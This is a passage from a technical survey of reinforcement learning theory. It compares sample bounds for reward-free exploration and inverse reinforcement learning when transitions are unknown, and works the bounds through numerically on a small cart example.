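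Ridel and Cohen add the last factor of H by letting the cart wait before it enters the corridors. The unknown probabilities now depend on the step at which the cart arrives, and each episode provides a sample for only one arrival time. A later reward can require the cart to leave at any of about H/4 steps and go to any of the cells at the ends of the corridors, so the learner has to study every combination of step and cell. The resulting lower bound of order H³S²A/ε² matches the upper bound of Ménard and colleagues. It doesn't strictly cover the cart's target of 0.5, because the proof requires ε to be at most 0.2 at this horizon.

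### Between one reward and every reward

The packing argument needs exponentially many rewards. Jin and colleagues left open whether a shorter list would require fewer samples, and *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* soon showed that it does. Its algorithm, UCBZero, runs a standard optimistic learner with all rewards set to zero. Its sample bound matches that learner's bound with a single visible reward, up to a logarithm of the list's length.

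The logarithm appears because we split the total failure probability δ equally among the m rewards, allowing each δ/m. The number of episodes depends on the failure probability only through a logarithm, so log(1/δ) becomes log(m/δ) = log(1/δ) + log m. For the cart, with δ = 0.05, the factor log(SAH/δ) is 9.7. Having 100 rewards adds 4.6 to this factor, which raises the number of episodes by about half, and having 100,000 rewards slightly more than doubles the number of episodes. Ménard and colleagues also list a lower bound that contains log m, for transitions that stay the same at every step.

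Preparing for a list of m rewards takes more samples than preparing for every possible reward only when log m exceeds roughly S, the number of states. For the cart, the list would need about e²⁰, or 485 million, rewards. With 2,000 cells, m would need to have 869 digits.

| Rewards served | Result | Main term | Episodes for the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward | Jin and colleagues, upper bound | H⁵S²A/ε² | 640,000,000 |
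| Every reward | Ménard and colleagues, upper bound | H³S²A/ε² | 6,400,000 |
| Every reward | Ridel and Cohen, lower bound | H³S²A/ε² | 6,400,000 |
| Short fixed list | *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, upper bound | H⁵SA/ε² | 32,000,000 |
| Short fixed list | Li and colleagues; Ridel and Cohen, upper bounds | H³SA/ε² | 320,000 |
| One reward, visible from the start | Domingues and colleagues, lower bound | H³SA/ε² | 320,000 |

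The factor of 20 between one reward and every reward probably overstates the difference for a problem as small as the cart's. Ménard and colleagues' bound adds S to the confidence logarithm instead of multiplying the logarithm by S. That logarithm is about 11 for the cart, so adding S = 20 roughly triples it. The proof contains further logarithms, but the full factor of S appears only when S is much larger than log(1/δ).

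The guarantee for a list of rewards holds only if the list is drawn up without using the transition data. If a designer watches the cart, dislikes what it does and changes the reward, the new reward depends on the data. One solution is to list in advance all the revisions that might come up. If the reward has five adjustable weights with ten settings each, the list contains 100,000 rewards, and the designer can switch among them without losing the guarantee. For kinds of changes the designer did not foresee, only the guarantee for every reward is enough.

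### When the later reward is an estimate

If the environment emits rewards, the learner can record them while it explores. Jin and colleagues note that this experience is enough to estimate the reward too, because the cart visits every significant combination many times. In other cases, people supply ratings after the exploration or compare pairs of trajectories from the collected data.

Suppose the cart plans with r̂ instead of r, and every entry of r̂ is within ε_R of the truth. The transition data guarantee a loss of at most ε_P when we measure it with r̂. By the simulation lemma, changing from r̂ to r alters the value of any policy by at most Hε_R, and planning can double the effect. The total loss is therefore at most

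ε_P + 2Hε_R.

If the 0.5 is divided equally between the two terms, ε_R can be at most 0.25/20 = 0.0125. Halving ε_P quadruples the main terms, to 1.28 million episodes for one reward and 25.6 million for every reward.

The choice between these two figures depends on whether the data for r̂ are independent of the transition samples. If they are, r̂ counts as one fixed reward, even though nobody knew it in advance. If a person rates the same episodes that the cart uses for P̂, r̂ may depend on the sampling errors in P̂, and the guarantee for a single reward no longer applies. The cart can avoid this by setting aside separate episodes for the rater. Even if that doubles the driving, the increase is much smaller than a factor of S.

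The derivation for the exploration policy also gives the number of ratings needed. Suppose a person scores every push in M of the episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Replacing σ with this constant gives a value error of order √(SAH²/M), so about SAH²/ε² = 32,000 rated episodes are enough for an error of 0.5. That is a tenth of the number needed for the transitions, but it requires 320,000 individual ratings. If the reward is the same at every step, the learner can average scores across steps, and about 32,000 ratings are enough.

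### Dividing the effort

Driving is usually cheaper than rating, so the transitions should get the smaller share of the permitted error. If ratings cost 27 times as much as driving for the same contribution to the loss, the earlier rule for splitting the error gives 0.375 of the 0.5 to the reward and 0.125 to the transitions. The cart then has to drive 16 times as many episodes as it would if the transitions got the whole 0.5, but the total cost is 43% lower than with an even split.

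The driving also has two stages. In Ridel and Cohen's algorithm, finding the exploration policy takes on the order of S²AH⁴/ε episodes, or 32 million for the cart. Collecting the data for P̂ takes another 320,000 episodes for a short list of rewards, or 6.4 million for every reward. The first stage therefore accounts for 99% of the episodes in one case and 83% in the other, and the algorithm doesn't use any of those first-stage episodes to estimate P̂.

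The balance between the two stages depends on the accuracy ε, because the first stage grows as 1/ε and the second as 1/ε². The stages are equal at ε = 1/(HS) = 0.005 for a short list of rewards, and at ε = 1/H = 0.1 for every reward. This is still a large improvement on Li and colleagues' algorithm, whose additional term Ridel and Cohen put at H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, or about 82 trillion episodes for the cart.

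RF-Express has no separate first stage. At the cart's target of 0.5, its bound is 6.4 million episodes to cover every reward, which is lower than Ridel and Cohen's 32 million to cover a short list, although both figures leave out very large constants. For a target this loose, knowing the list in advance doesn't improve the best guarantee, but it begins to help once ε is small enough for the second stage to matter.

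### When the transitions have more structure

The figures above assume that P varies by step. For a floor that is equally slippery throughout the episode, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) proves a bound of order S²A/ε² when the total reward of an episode is at most 1. On that scale the cart's target is 0.05, so the main term is 640,000 episodes to cover all reward functions, a tenth of the previous figure. The bound depends on the horizon only through logarithms, and it allows the whole reward to arrive in a single step, as it does at the charger.

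With many states, even S²A is too large, and the learner needs a model that relates different states. In a linear model, d known features describe each state and action, and every transition probability is a weighted sum of these features. The expected value of the next state is then also a weighted sum of the d features, whatever the reward. To predict this value, the learner only has to estimate d weights for each step, so d can replace S in the bound.

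Ménard and colleagues cite a bound by Wang and colleagues (2020) of order d³H⁶/ε² episodes for reward-free exploration with a linear model. With ten features (d = 10) and the cart's horizon and target, this comes to 4 billion episodes, compared with 6.4 million for a table with 20 cells and 64 billion for one with 2,000. The linear and tabular bounds are equal at 500 cells. The linear bound stays the same as the number of cells grows, provided that ten features still describe the floor correctly.

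A low-rank model has the same form, but the learner doesn't know the features and has to find them in a set of candidates. The number of episodes the learner needs then also depends on the size of this set, typically through its logarithm.

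## Inferring a reward from demonstrations when the transitions are estimated too

People who can't write down a reward or score every push may still drive the cart well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward from such an expert's behaviour. The transitions matter even before planning begins, because what we can infer about the expert's reward from a push depends on where that push was likely to lead.

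Suppose the expert always makes the same push in the same cell at the same step, and the learner can ask about any of the 200 combinations of cell and step. If the learner knows P, 200 questions are enough to work out every reward that explains the expert. If it doesn't, the main term of the best bound is 7.4 million simulator calls for an error of at most 0.5 in each reward, which is still too inaccurate to guarantee a good policy. Copying the expert takes about 4,000 demonstrations and no knowledge of P. (Unless stated otherwise, the figures omit constants and most logarithms, and S is again the 20 cells available at each step.)

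### Which rewards explain the expert

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. Some of these rewards don't show what the expert was trying to achieve. A reward of 0 everywhere is always feasible because it makes all policies equally good. A reward of 1 for every action the expert would take and 0 for every other action is also feasible, whatever the transitions are.

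Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole set with one formula:

r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − Σ over s' of P_h(s'|s,a)·V_{h+1}(s') − g_h(s,a)

V is the expert's value function under this reward and is zero after the last step. The penalty g is zero for pushes the expert makes and can be any non-negative number for pushes the expert avoids.

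We can check the formula by moving the sum to the left-hand side. The left-hand side is then the value of making push a and following the expert afterwards, and the right-hand side is V − g. Pushes that the expert makes are worth exactly V, and all others are worth V or less, so the expert is optimal. (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, print a plus sign before the sum. This must be a misprint, since the calculation works only with a minus.)

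A two-step example shows how the transition probabilities P affect the inferred reward. A cart moves on a floor with two cells, a bay and a charger, and starts in the bay. At step one it can drive or rest. Driving earns nothing and reaches the charger with probability 0.8, while resting keeps the cart in the bay and earns an unknown reward w. At step two the cart earns 1 if it is at the charger and 0 if it is in the bay. The expert chooses to drive at step one.

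The value of driving is 0.8·1 = 0.8, so V = 0.8 in the bay at step one. The next value after resting is 0, so the formula gives w = 0.8 − g. Since g can't be negative, the demonstration implies that w is at most 0.8. A learner that estimates the chance of arrival at 0.7 will conclude that w is at most 0.7, and one that estimates it at 0.9 will conclude that w is at most 0.9.

If w is really 0.75, the first of these learners rules out the true reward. A thousand more observations of the expert choosing to drive won't correct this error unless the learner also records where the cart ends up.

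### Two sources of error in the inferred reward

Take any feasible reward r, with its V and g. We can build a counterpart r̂ from the same V and the same penalties, but with P̂ in place of P and with the learner's own list of the pushes that the expert makes. Subtracting one formula from the other gives an error bound with two parts:

|r̂_h(s,a) − r_h(s,a)| ≤ g_h(s,a)·m_h(s,a) + |Σ over s' of (P̂_h(s'|s,a) − P_h(s'|s,a))·V_{h+1}(s')|

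Here g is the penalty that would apply if the expert avoided the push, and m is 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever makes the push and 0 otherwise. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) proved the discounted version, and Lindner and colleagues extended it to episodes.

The first part of the error comes from the expert's policy. One mistake about that policy can shift a reward by as much as the entire remaining return, but the learner can remove this error completely because it only needs to know whether the expert ever makes a push, not how often. If the expert always makes the same push in a given cell at a given step, one observation for each cell and step is enough.

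An expert who sometimes chooses at random between equally good pushes is harder to learn from. A push that the expert makes 1% of the time takes about 300 observations to detect with 95% confidence. If the learner misses it, the estimated set of rewards becomes too large, because it includes rewards under which that push is bad.

The second part comes from the transitions, and it shrinks only gradually when they are random. In the two-cell example, where the learner estimates the probability of arriving as 0.7 instead of 0.8, this part is 0.1·1 = 0.1 for driving. The counterpart r̂ adds a reward of 0.1 for driving, which exactly offsets the learner's underestimate of arrivals.

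The bound is an upper limit, so a closer counterpart may exist. If w is 0.75, the learner can also explain the expert's behavior by adding 0.025 to the reward for driving and subtracting 0.025 from w.

### The price of the whole feasible set

To turn this into a sample count, we need to define the error ε. Metelli and colleagues (2023) require every reward in the true set to have a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε at every cell, push and step. They also require every reward in the estimated set to have such a counterpart in the true set, because otherwise a learner could succeed by declaring every reward feasible.

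With a simulator, the number of calls needed in the worst case is then of order

H³SA·(log(1/δ) + S)/ε².

For the cart at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 80,000·23/0.25, or about 7.4 million samples. Metelli and colleagues prove this lower bound assuming that the learner already knows the expert's policy. That leaves P as the only unknown in the formula for r. If the learner knew P too, it would need no samples, so all of them are needed to estimate the transitions.

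The powers of H come from the second part of the error bound. The values of the next cells can differ by up to about H, so an error of ε takes on the order of H²/ε² samples for each of the SAH combinations, or SAH³/ε² in total. When a learner plans for a known reward, the error can be bounded using the total variance over an episode instead of each step's variance separately, which saves a factor of H. That saving isn't available here because each entry of the reward has to be accurate on its own. If P is the same at every step, H³ becomes H².

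As in reward-free exploration, the term S appears because P̂ has to be accurate for many value functions at once, and the proof uses the same kind of packing construction. The term log(1/δ) comes from a simpler example, similar to the warehouse where one push is slightly more likely than the others to reach the good cell. The learner has to find that push. If it doesn't, a reward for reaching the good cell would make the expert's choice look optimal when it isn't.

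A simple algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In each round, it calls the simulator once for every combination of state, action and time step, updates the estimated transition model P̂, and calculates how large the reward error could still be for each combination. It stops when the largest of these errors is below ε.

The upper and lower bounds again match much less closely in actual numbers. The lower bound requires a horizon of at least 12, so it doesn't apply to the cart, whose horizon is slightly too short. With 12 steps, ε = 0.025 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound with its constants is about 1.2 million calls and the upper bound is about 540 billion.

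Even with the true transitions, planning with a reward that is off by ε can lose up to 2Hε, so guaranteeing a good policy, one that loses at most 0.5, requires ε = 0.5/20 = 0.025. That raises the main term from 7.4 million calls to 2.9 billion. The larger figure may be far too pessimistic, because errors are rarely all in the worst direction. Metelli and colleagues leave lower bounds for the policy's loss to future work.

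The guarantee also concerns a reward that explains the expert's behavior, which may not be the expert's own reward. A reward of 0 everywhere has no error by this measure, yet it makes every policy equally good. More data about P can't resolve that ambiguity.

The earlier bound in Metelli and colleagues (2021) has no extra factor of S. It requires a counterpart for only one chosen reward from each set, and it measures error in the optimal values. For the discounted cart, the bound is of order SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²), or 3.2 million calls, compared with 320,000 for planning with a known reward. Their learner infers the reward in one environment and plans in another whose transitions it knows. The usual variance argument requires both steps to use the same transitions, so Metelli and colleagues couldn't use it to remove the extra factor of the horizon.

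### AceIRL explores without a simulator

The algorithm AceIRL, from Lindner and colleagues, learns by driving. In each cell the cart visits, the expert recommends a push, but the cart doesn't have to follow the advice. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It estimates P̂ and the expert's pushes, and calculates how large the error in the inferred reward could be for each combination.
2. It uses any IRL method to pick one reward from the estimated feasible set, and keeps all policies that are nearly optimal under that reward in the estimated model.
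3. It looks for the driving policy that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the policies it has kept. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.
4. It drives a batch of episodes with that policy, then checks whether the remaining error is small enough to stop.

A simpler version, AceIRL Greedy, skips the second and third steps and drives the cart to wherever the total uncertainty is largest, much as RF-Express does. Both versions need on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples, which matches Lindner and colleagues' bound for uniform sampling with a simulator. For the cart, that is 32 million transitions, or 3.2 million episodes. The full version also has a second bound, which can be lower when the expert's pushes are clearly better than the others.

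Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to bring a normalised loss below 0.4, where 0 is the best policy's loss and 1 is the worst policy's. In Four Paths, one of their test environments, the learner starts where four chains of states meet. The chains have random transition probabilities, and only one leads to a reward.

| Environment | Uniform sampling with a simulator | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | AceIRL |
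|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random MDPs | 22 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

The figures are averages over 50 runs. In the first two environments, AceIRL needed about 40% and 50% fewer samples than random exploration, but nearly six times as many as uniform sampling with a simulator. In the last two, states were easy to reach and the choice of method made little difference. Batch size had a large effect. With 200 episodes per batch instead of 50, AceIRL needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths and AceIRL Greedy needed 52,000.

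### A success criterion that is too easy to meet

The H⁵SA/ε² bound is hard to compare with the one for the whole feasible set, because AceIRL's definition of success is weaker. For every truly feasible reward, the estimated set must contain some reward whose optimal policies in the estimated model also do well under the true transitions. The reward that gives 1 for each of the expert's pushes and 0 for all others always meets this requirement, because its only optimal policy is the expert's. Every reward in the estimated set must also have a suitable match in the true set, and the reward that is 0 everywhere can be that match. Taken literally, this definition would let a learner that knew a deterministic expert's policy succeed without any data about P.

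Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that this criterion can give an error of 0 when the inferred rewards are a distance of 1 from the true ones by their own measure. To measure the distance, they build one reward with P and one with P̂ from the same V and g, then compare the values that a policy earns under the two rewards in the real environment. The distance is the largest difference over all policies and all choices of V and g. They also recalculate how many episodes AceIRL needs when its error bounds have to hold for all value functions at once, and get H⁴S²A/ε², or 64 million for the cart.

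Their own algorithm first runs the reward-free exploration method of Li, Yan and colleagues. It then applies the formula for r with P̂ and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. With high probability, this keeps the inferred reward below the true one everywhere.

| Result without a simulator | Main term, in episodes | The cart |
|---|---|---|
| AceIRL, original bound | H⁴SA/ε² | 3,200,000 |
| AceIRL, recalculated by Zhao and colleagues | H⁴S²A/ε² | 64,000,000 |
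| Zhao and colleagues, upper bound | H⁴S²A/ε² | 64,000,000 |
| Zhao and colleagues, lower bound | H³SA·min(S,A)/ε² | 1,280,000 |

The upper bound applies only if ε is at most 1/(H⁹(SA)⁶), which is about 4·10⁻²¹ for the cart. It therefore describes how the number of samples needed grows for extremely small errors, and gives no guarantee for a target error of 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning "in a certain sense". How the two compare depends on which ordinary problem we choose. Their IRL bound grows with S and A at the same rate as the bound for reward-free exploration, which takes 6.4 million episodes for the cart, but it has an extra factor of H that may not be necessary. Learning a policy for a single visible reward takes only 320,000 episodes. If only a short list of candidate value functions matters, the logarithm of the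 list's length replaces one factor of S in the IRL bound, just as it does when the learner explores for a fixed list of rewards.

### Using the same transition estimate twice

When a learner infers a reward with P̂ and then plans with the same P̂, the errors from the two steps cancel for the expert's policy. Planning adds the expected next value under P̂ to r̂, but r̂ already contains the same term with a minus sign, so the sum is V − g. The expert's pushes are therefore worth V, and no other push is worth more, however wrong P̂ is.

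The exact formula for the value error gives the same result. For each push, it adds the reward error r̂ − r to the transition error Σ (P̂ − P)·V̂. If r̂ comes from the same V and g as r, and the learner is right about the expert's pushes, the two terms cancel for each push along the expert's route.

The cancellation has limits, as the two-cell example shows. Suppose the true w is 0.5, so resting instead of driving loses 0.3. The learner estimates the chance of arrival at 0.9, so it may choose any w up to 0.9.

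| Inferred w | Transitions used to plan | Value of driving | Value of resting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | estimated | 0.9 | 0.85 | drives, no loss |
| 0.85 | true | 0.8 | 0.85 | rests, loses 0.3 |
| 0.9 | estimated | 0.9 | 0.9 | tie, may lose 0.3 |
| 0.6 | either | 0.9 or 0.8 | 0.6 | drives, no loss |

In the second row, a better estimate of the transitions makes the policy worse because the inferred reward contains an error that only the old P̂ cancels. A learner that improves P̂ should therefore infer the reward again before planning.

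In the third row, the expert's policy is still optimal in the estimated model, but another policy ties with it, so the reward gives the learner no basis for choosing the right one. Choosing a reward that makes the expert's pushes better by a clear margin avoids the tie and also protects against later changes in P̂, as in the last row. Metelli and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of choosing one reward from the estimated set in 200 random environments. Maximising the margin was among the methods whose error fell quickly. When the reward was chosen at random from the set, the error fell more slowly and didn't get close to zero as easily.

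The cancellation also works only for the policy the learner attributes to the expert. If the learner guessed the expert's push in some cell, planning reproduces that guess.

### Large state spaces and imperfect experts

The feasible set is usually harder to learn than it looks in a table with 20 cells. The formula for r requires the expert's pushes in every cell, including cells the expert never visits. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, note that earlier theory either took the expert's policy as known or let the learner ask about it in any state. They instead use a finite set of demonstrations and a simulator, with continuous states and actions.

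Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, point out that no earlier algorithm for the feasible set could handle large state spaces, and study the problem in linear models. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) concludes that learning the feasible set efficiently requires stronger assumptions about the problem's structure than ordinary reinforcement learning does. It proposes grading rewards by how well they fit the expert's behaviour. In the two-cell example, w = 0.81 and w = 1 are both infeasible, but the expert loses only 0.01 by driving under the first, compared with 0.2 under the second.

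Experts also make mistakes, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how far they fall short of the best policy. The learner keeps the rewards that no demonstrator rules out. Suppose one person drives to the charger and loses at most 0.1, while another rests in the bay and loses at most 0.3. The first demonstration implies that w is at most 0.9, and the second that it is at least 0.5. A perfect expert who drives could never reveal the lower limit. Both limits depend on P, so an estimated chance of arrival of 0.7 would change them to 0.8 and 0.4.

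Kim and colleagues' theory assumes the transitions are known. So does *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), in which the learner chooses the dynamics in which the expert demonstrates the task. In the paper's experiments, this learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. These advances get more information from each demonstration, but they don't reduce the number of samples needed to estimate P.

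### Copying the expert without inferring a reward

A learner that only has to behave like the expert in the same environment doesn't need to infer a reward. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's push whenever the demonstrations include the current cell and step. If the expert is deterministic and the learner has N demonstrations, the probability that the cart is in a cell no demonstration visited at that step is at most about S/N. Over H steps this adds up to SH/N, and each such event can reduce the total reward by up to H. The expected loss is therefore at most about SH²/N, so 20·100/0.5 = 4,000 demonstrations are enough for the cart.

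Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove an upper bound of this order and a matching lower bound in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The lower bound holds even if the learner can drive the cart itself for N episodes and ask the expert what to do in each cell it visits.

A learner that knows P needs fewer demonstrations, because it can calculate how often the expert visits the cells that the demonstrations cover and has to estimate only the remainder. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the loss is then at most of order SH^1.5/N, so about 1,300 demonstrations are enough for the cart.

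A learner that doesn't know P can get the same benefit by exploring. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* that SH^1.5/ε demonstrations are enough if the learner also explores for on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes. For the cart, that is 6.4 million episodes, the same as for reward-free exploration, which their method uses. Exploring saves about 2,700 demonstrations, so it is worthwhile only if collecting one demonstration costs more than running about 2,300 episodes of unattended driving.

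The count can be lower when the expert visits few cells and visits them often. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calculates how many demonstrations the learner needs to see every state the expert visits. If the rarest of these states appears in a demonstration with probability p, log(S/δ)/p demonstrations are enough, where S is the number of states and δ is the allowed probability of missing one. With 20 cells, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 600 demonstrations. If the expert's push depends only on the cell, the learner can then copy it in every cell the expert visits.

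Inferring rewards from the same kind of data takes far more demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues consider complete recordings of the expert, which include the next states and so also provide data about P. Their bound for learning rewards that are accurate along the expert's routes is of order H³S²/ε² demonstrations, or 1.6 million for the cart. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions because the learner needs accurate rewards only for the pushes the expert makes.

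The gap can close if the learner knows P and the reward has a simple form. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies experts who choose at random but favour actions with higher values, and rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. When the transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, the divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's falls in proportion to d/n with n demonstrations. Earlier IRL guarantees fell only as 1/√n, so cutting the error to a tenth required 100 times as many demonstrations, rather than ten times as many. Behavioural cloning achieves the same d/n rate when a similarly simple formula with d features describes the expert's policy, so the better method depends on whether the expert's goal or behaviour is easier to describe.

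Copying an expert's policy can work poorly when the environment changes. Metelli and colleagues (2021) tested this on a grid of nine cells with an obstacle in the middle that blocked the agent with some probability. That probability was 0.8 during the expert's demonstrations. When it was also 0.8 for the learner, copying worked about as well as inferring a reward. As they lowered the learner's probability to 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the copied policy got worse, while the inferred reward still led to an optimal policy.

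## When a small transition error gives a very different reward

If rewards are restricted only in size, a small error in P̂ changes the feasible reward set only slightly. Suppose, for example, that there are two steps, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the learner knows which actions the expert takes. If P̂ has an L1 error of 0.01, each reward that is feasible under the true transitions is within 0.04 of one that is feasible under P̂. But the feasible set is large, so most methods restrict it further. Metelli and colleagues (2023) show that under three common restrictions, a tiny error in P̂ can lead to a very different reward, or to none at all.

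### Three restrictions that break the smooth bound

Many methods assume that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose a single push takes the cart from a junction to either a charger or a pit. Push A reaches the charger with probability 0.51 and push B with probability 0.5, and the expert always chooses A. Both pushes start from the same cell, so they have the same immediate reward. The expert's choice therefore implies that the charger is worth at least as much as the pit. A learner that estimates the probabilities as 0.49 for push A and 0.5 for push B concludes that the pit is worth at least as much as the charger.

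If the true rewards are 1 for the charger and −1 for the pit, the closest rewards this learner can accept are 0 and 0, which are each off by 1. It may equally well settle on −1 and 1. The same happens if the true probability is 0.5001 and the estimate is 0.4999. No fixed number of samples rules out the mistake. Even when the learner knows that push B gives even odds, it needs about 10,000 samples to tell 0.51 from 0.5, and about 100 million to tell 0.5001 from 0.5.

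Without the restriction, the learner could keep the true rewards for the charger and the pit. It would explain the expert's choice by adding 0.01 to the immediate reward for push A and subtracting 0.01 from the reward for push B.

The reversed reward causes a loss of only 0.02 at the same junction, from choosing B instead of A. It causes a loss of 2 in a warehouse where one push always leads to the charger and another always leads to the pit.

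The second restriction is that the reward stays the same at every step. Suppose the cart starts in a bay and has two steps. In the bay, loading earns 1 and braking earns 0.99. The cart stays there with probability 0.5 after loading and 0.53 after braking. Otherwise it slides into a corridor, where every action earns 0.5. The expert brakes at step one, because the better chance of staying is worth slightly more than the 0.01 it gives up, and loads at step two.

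A learner that estimates 0.47 instead of 0.53 believes that braking makes the cart more likely to leave. The expert's choice at step two shows that loading earns at least as much as braking, so braking first makes sense only if the corridor is worth at least as much as the bay. The closest acceptable reward is 0.75 in both places, which is off by 0.25, and this gap doesn't shrink as the transition error shrinks. If the reward could vary by step, the learner would need to change only two of the step-one rewards, each by at most 0.015.

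The third restriction requires the expert's action to be better than every other action by a fixed margin. In a ten-step version of the junction example, the cart stays where it lands for the rest of the episode, earning 1 per step at the charger or −1 per step in the pit. Push A itself earns 1 and push B earns −1. If push A reaches the charger with probability 0.55, it is better than B by 2 + 2·0.05·9 = 2.9, so this reward satisfies a required margin of 2.5. If a learner estimates that probability as 0.5, both pushes seem equally likely to reach the charger. The largest advantage it can give push A is then 2, so no reward qualifies unless the rules also allow ties. An estimate of 0.52 is still too low, because it allows an advantage of only 2.36.

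Here the restriction alone causes the problem, since the expert's push is still the best one for the true reward, even under the wrong estimate. Maximising the margin avoids this, because the learner then accepts the largest margin possible under its model. Metelli and colleagues give no general rule for which restrictions are safe.

### Guarantees under slightly wrong transitions

Rewards that depend on where an action leads add another kind of ambiguity. Suppose a push is equally likely to reach the dock or slip. A reward of 1 for reaching the dock and −1 for slipping averages 0, and so does the opposite reward, so the demonstrator behaves the same way under both. If a learner estimates the chance of reaching the dock as 0.51, it computes averages of 0.02 and −0.02. The two rewards then rank policies in opposite orders in the learner's model, and the demonstrations can't show which reward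 is right.

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with the wrong transitions, however small the error, can't be sure of inferring a reward with the same optimal policies as the demonstrator's. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the learner has unlimited data about the demonstrator's policy. They also assume that the reward affects the demonstrator's behaviour only through its average for each action, which holds for demonstrators who always act optimally and for the usual models of demonstrators who choose partly at random.

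The authors point out that requiring identical optimal policies is strict. They expect nearly correct transitions to lead to similar policies, and leave that case to later work.

Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), replaces this requirement with a distance between rewards. The distance, called STARC, removes differences that don't affect how a reward ranks policies, then scales both rewards to the same size. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. The paper proves that, under similar assumptions, the distance can be 0.5 or more however small the transition error is.

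In the dock example, the two possible rewards are opposites in the learner's model, so they are a distance of 1 apart. Any reward the learner infers must be at least 0.5 away from one of them, which is where the limit of 0.5 comes from.

This result is consistent with the smooth bound because the two measure different things. Average rewards of 0.02 and −0.02 are close, but they are opposites on the STARC scale, which ignores size. The loss from confusing them may be tiny, and it can be large only if rewards can be large. For example, suppose a learner believes the probability of reaching the dock is 0.51. Adding 49 for the dock and −51 for slipping doesn't change the average reward it calculates, because 0.51·49 = 0.49·51. With the true probability of 0.5, the same addition lowers the average reward by 1. If rewards must stay between −1 and 1, an error of 0.01 in this probability can change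 the average by at most 0.02.

The 2024 paper finds a similar sensitivity to errors in the demonstrator's observed policy. Suppose a demonstrator slightly favours better actions, and one push is worth 0.001 more than another. In a standard model, the demonstrator picks the better push 50.025% of the time, and the learner needs about 16 million observations to identify that push. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, no policy error is small enough to guarantee that the reward distance stays below its maximum of 1. But misjudging how randomly the demonstrator acts is harmless in the standard models, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward.

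Because these theorems cover the worst case, one pair of badly confused rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards could remove such pairs, but this helps only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. The junction example shows that even a correct restriction can magnify the effect of a transition error.

### When the demonstrator has the dynamics wrong

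So far we have assumed that the demonstrator knows the true transitions. People often don't, and a learner can then infer the wrong reward even if its P̂ is perfect.

In the earlier example with a bay and a charger, driving reaches the charger with probability 0.8 and earns 1 there, while resting earns an unknown reward w. Suppose w is 0.85, but the demonstrator believes that driving succeeds with probability 0.9. The demonstrator drives, although resting would be better. A learner that uses the true 0.8 concludes that w is at most 0.8, which rules out the true value. More transition data won't correct this, because the learner already has the right probability.

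The learner needs two transition models here. If it infers the reward with the demonstrator's 0.9, it correctly concludes that w is at most 0.9. It should then plan with the true 0.8. If it learns from other evidence that w is 0.85, it will rest and do better than the demonstrator.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much such mistakes matter. Their learner picks the reward parameters that make the demonstrations most likely under its model of the demonstrator. In the worst case, the error in these parameters can be almost as large as their allowed range permits, even when the demonstrator's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state. The proof uses continuous actions, such as how hard to push, and changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. This barely alters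 the overall behaviour but completely changes which reward fits best. The authors consider this worst case unlikely in practice.

They also prove a smooth bound under two extra assumptions. One is that the data identify a single best reward. The other is strong log-concavity, which means roughly that an action that becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises doesn't become more likely again later. They give a simple navigation problem where this fails. If Δ is the largest L1 difference between the demonstrator's believed transitions and those the learner attributes to the demonstrator, their results combine to give

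expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ 4·A·R_max·Δ / (c(1−γ)²),

where R_max is the largest reward and c measures how strongly the log-concavity assumption holds. For four actions, γ = 0.9 and R_max = c = 1, the right-hand side is 1,600Δ. To guarantee an error of 0.1 in the parameters, Δ must be at most about 0.000006. Halving the guaranteed error requires Δ to be four times smaller. The error does go to zero with Δ, but the bound is too loose to be of much use in planning a project.

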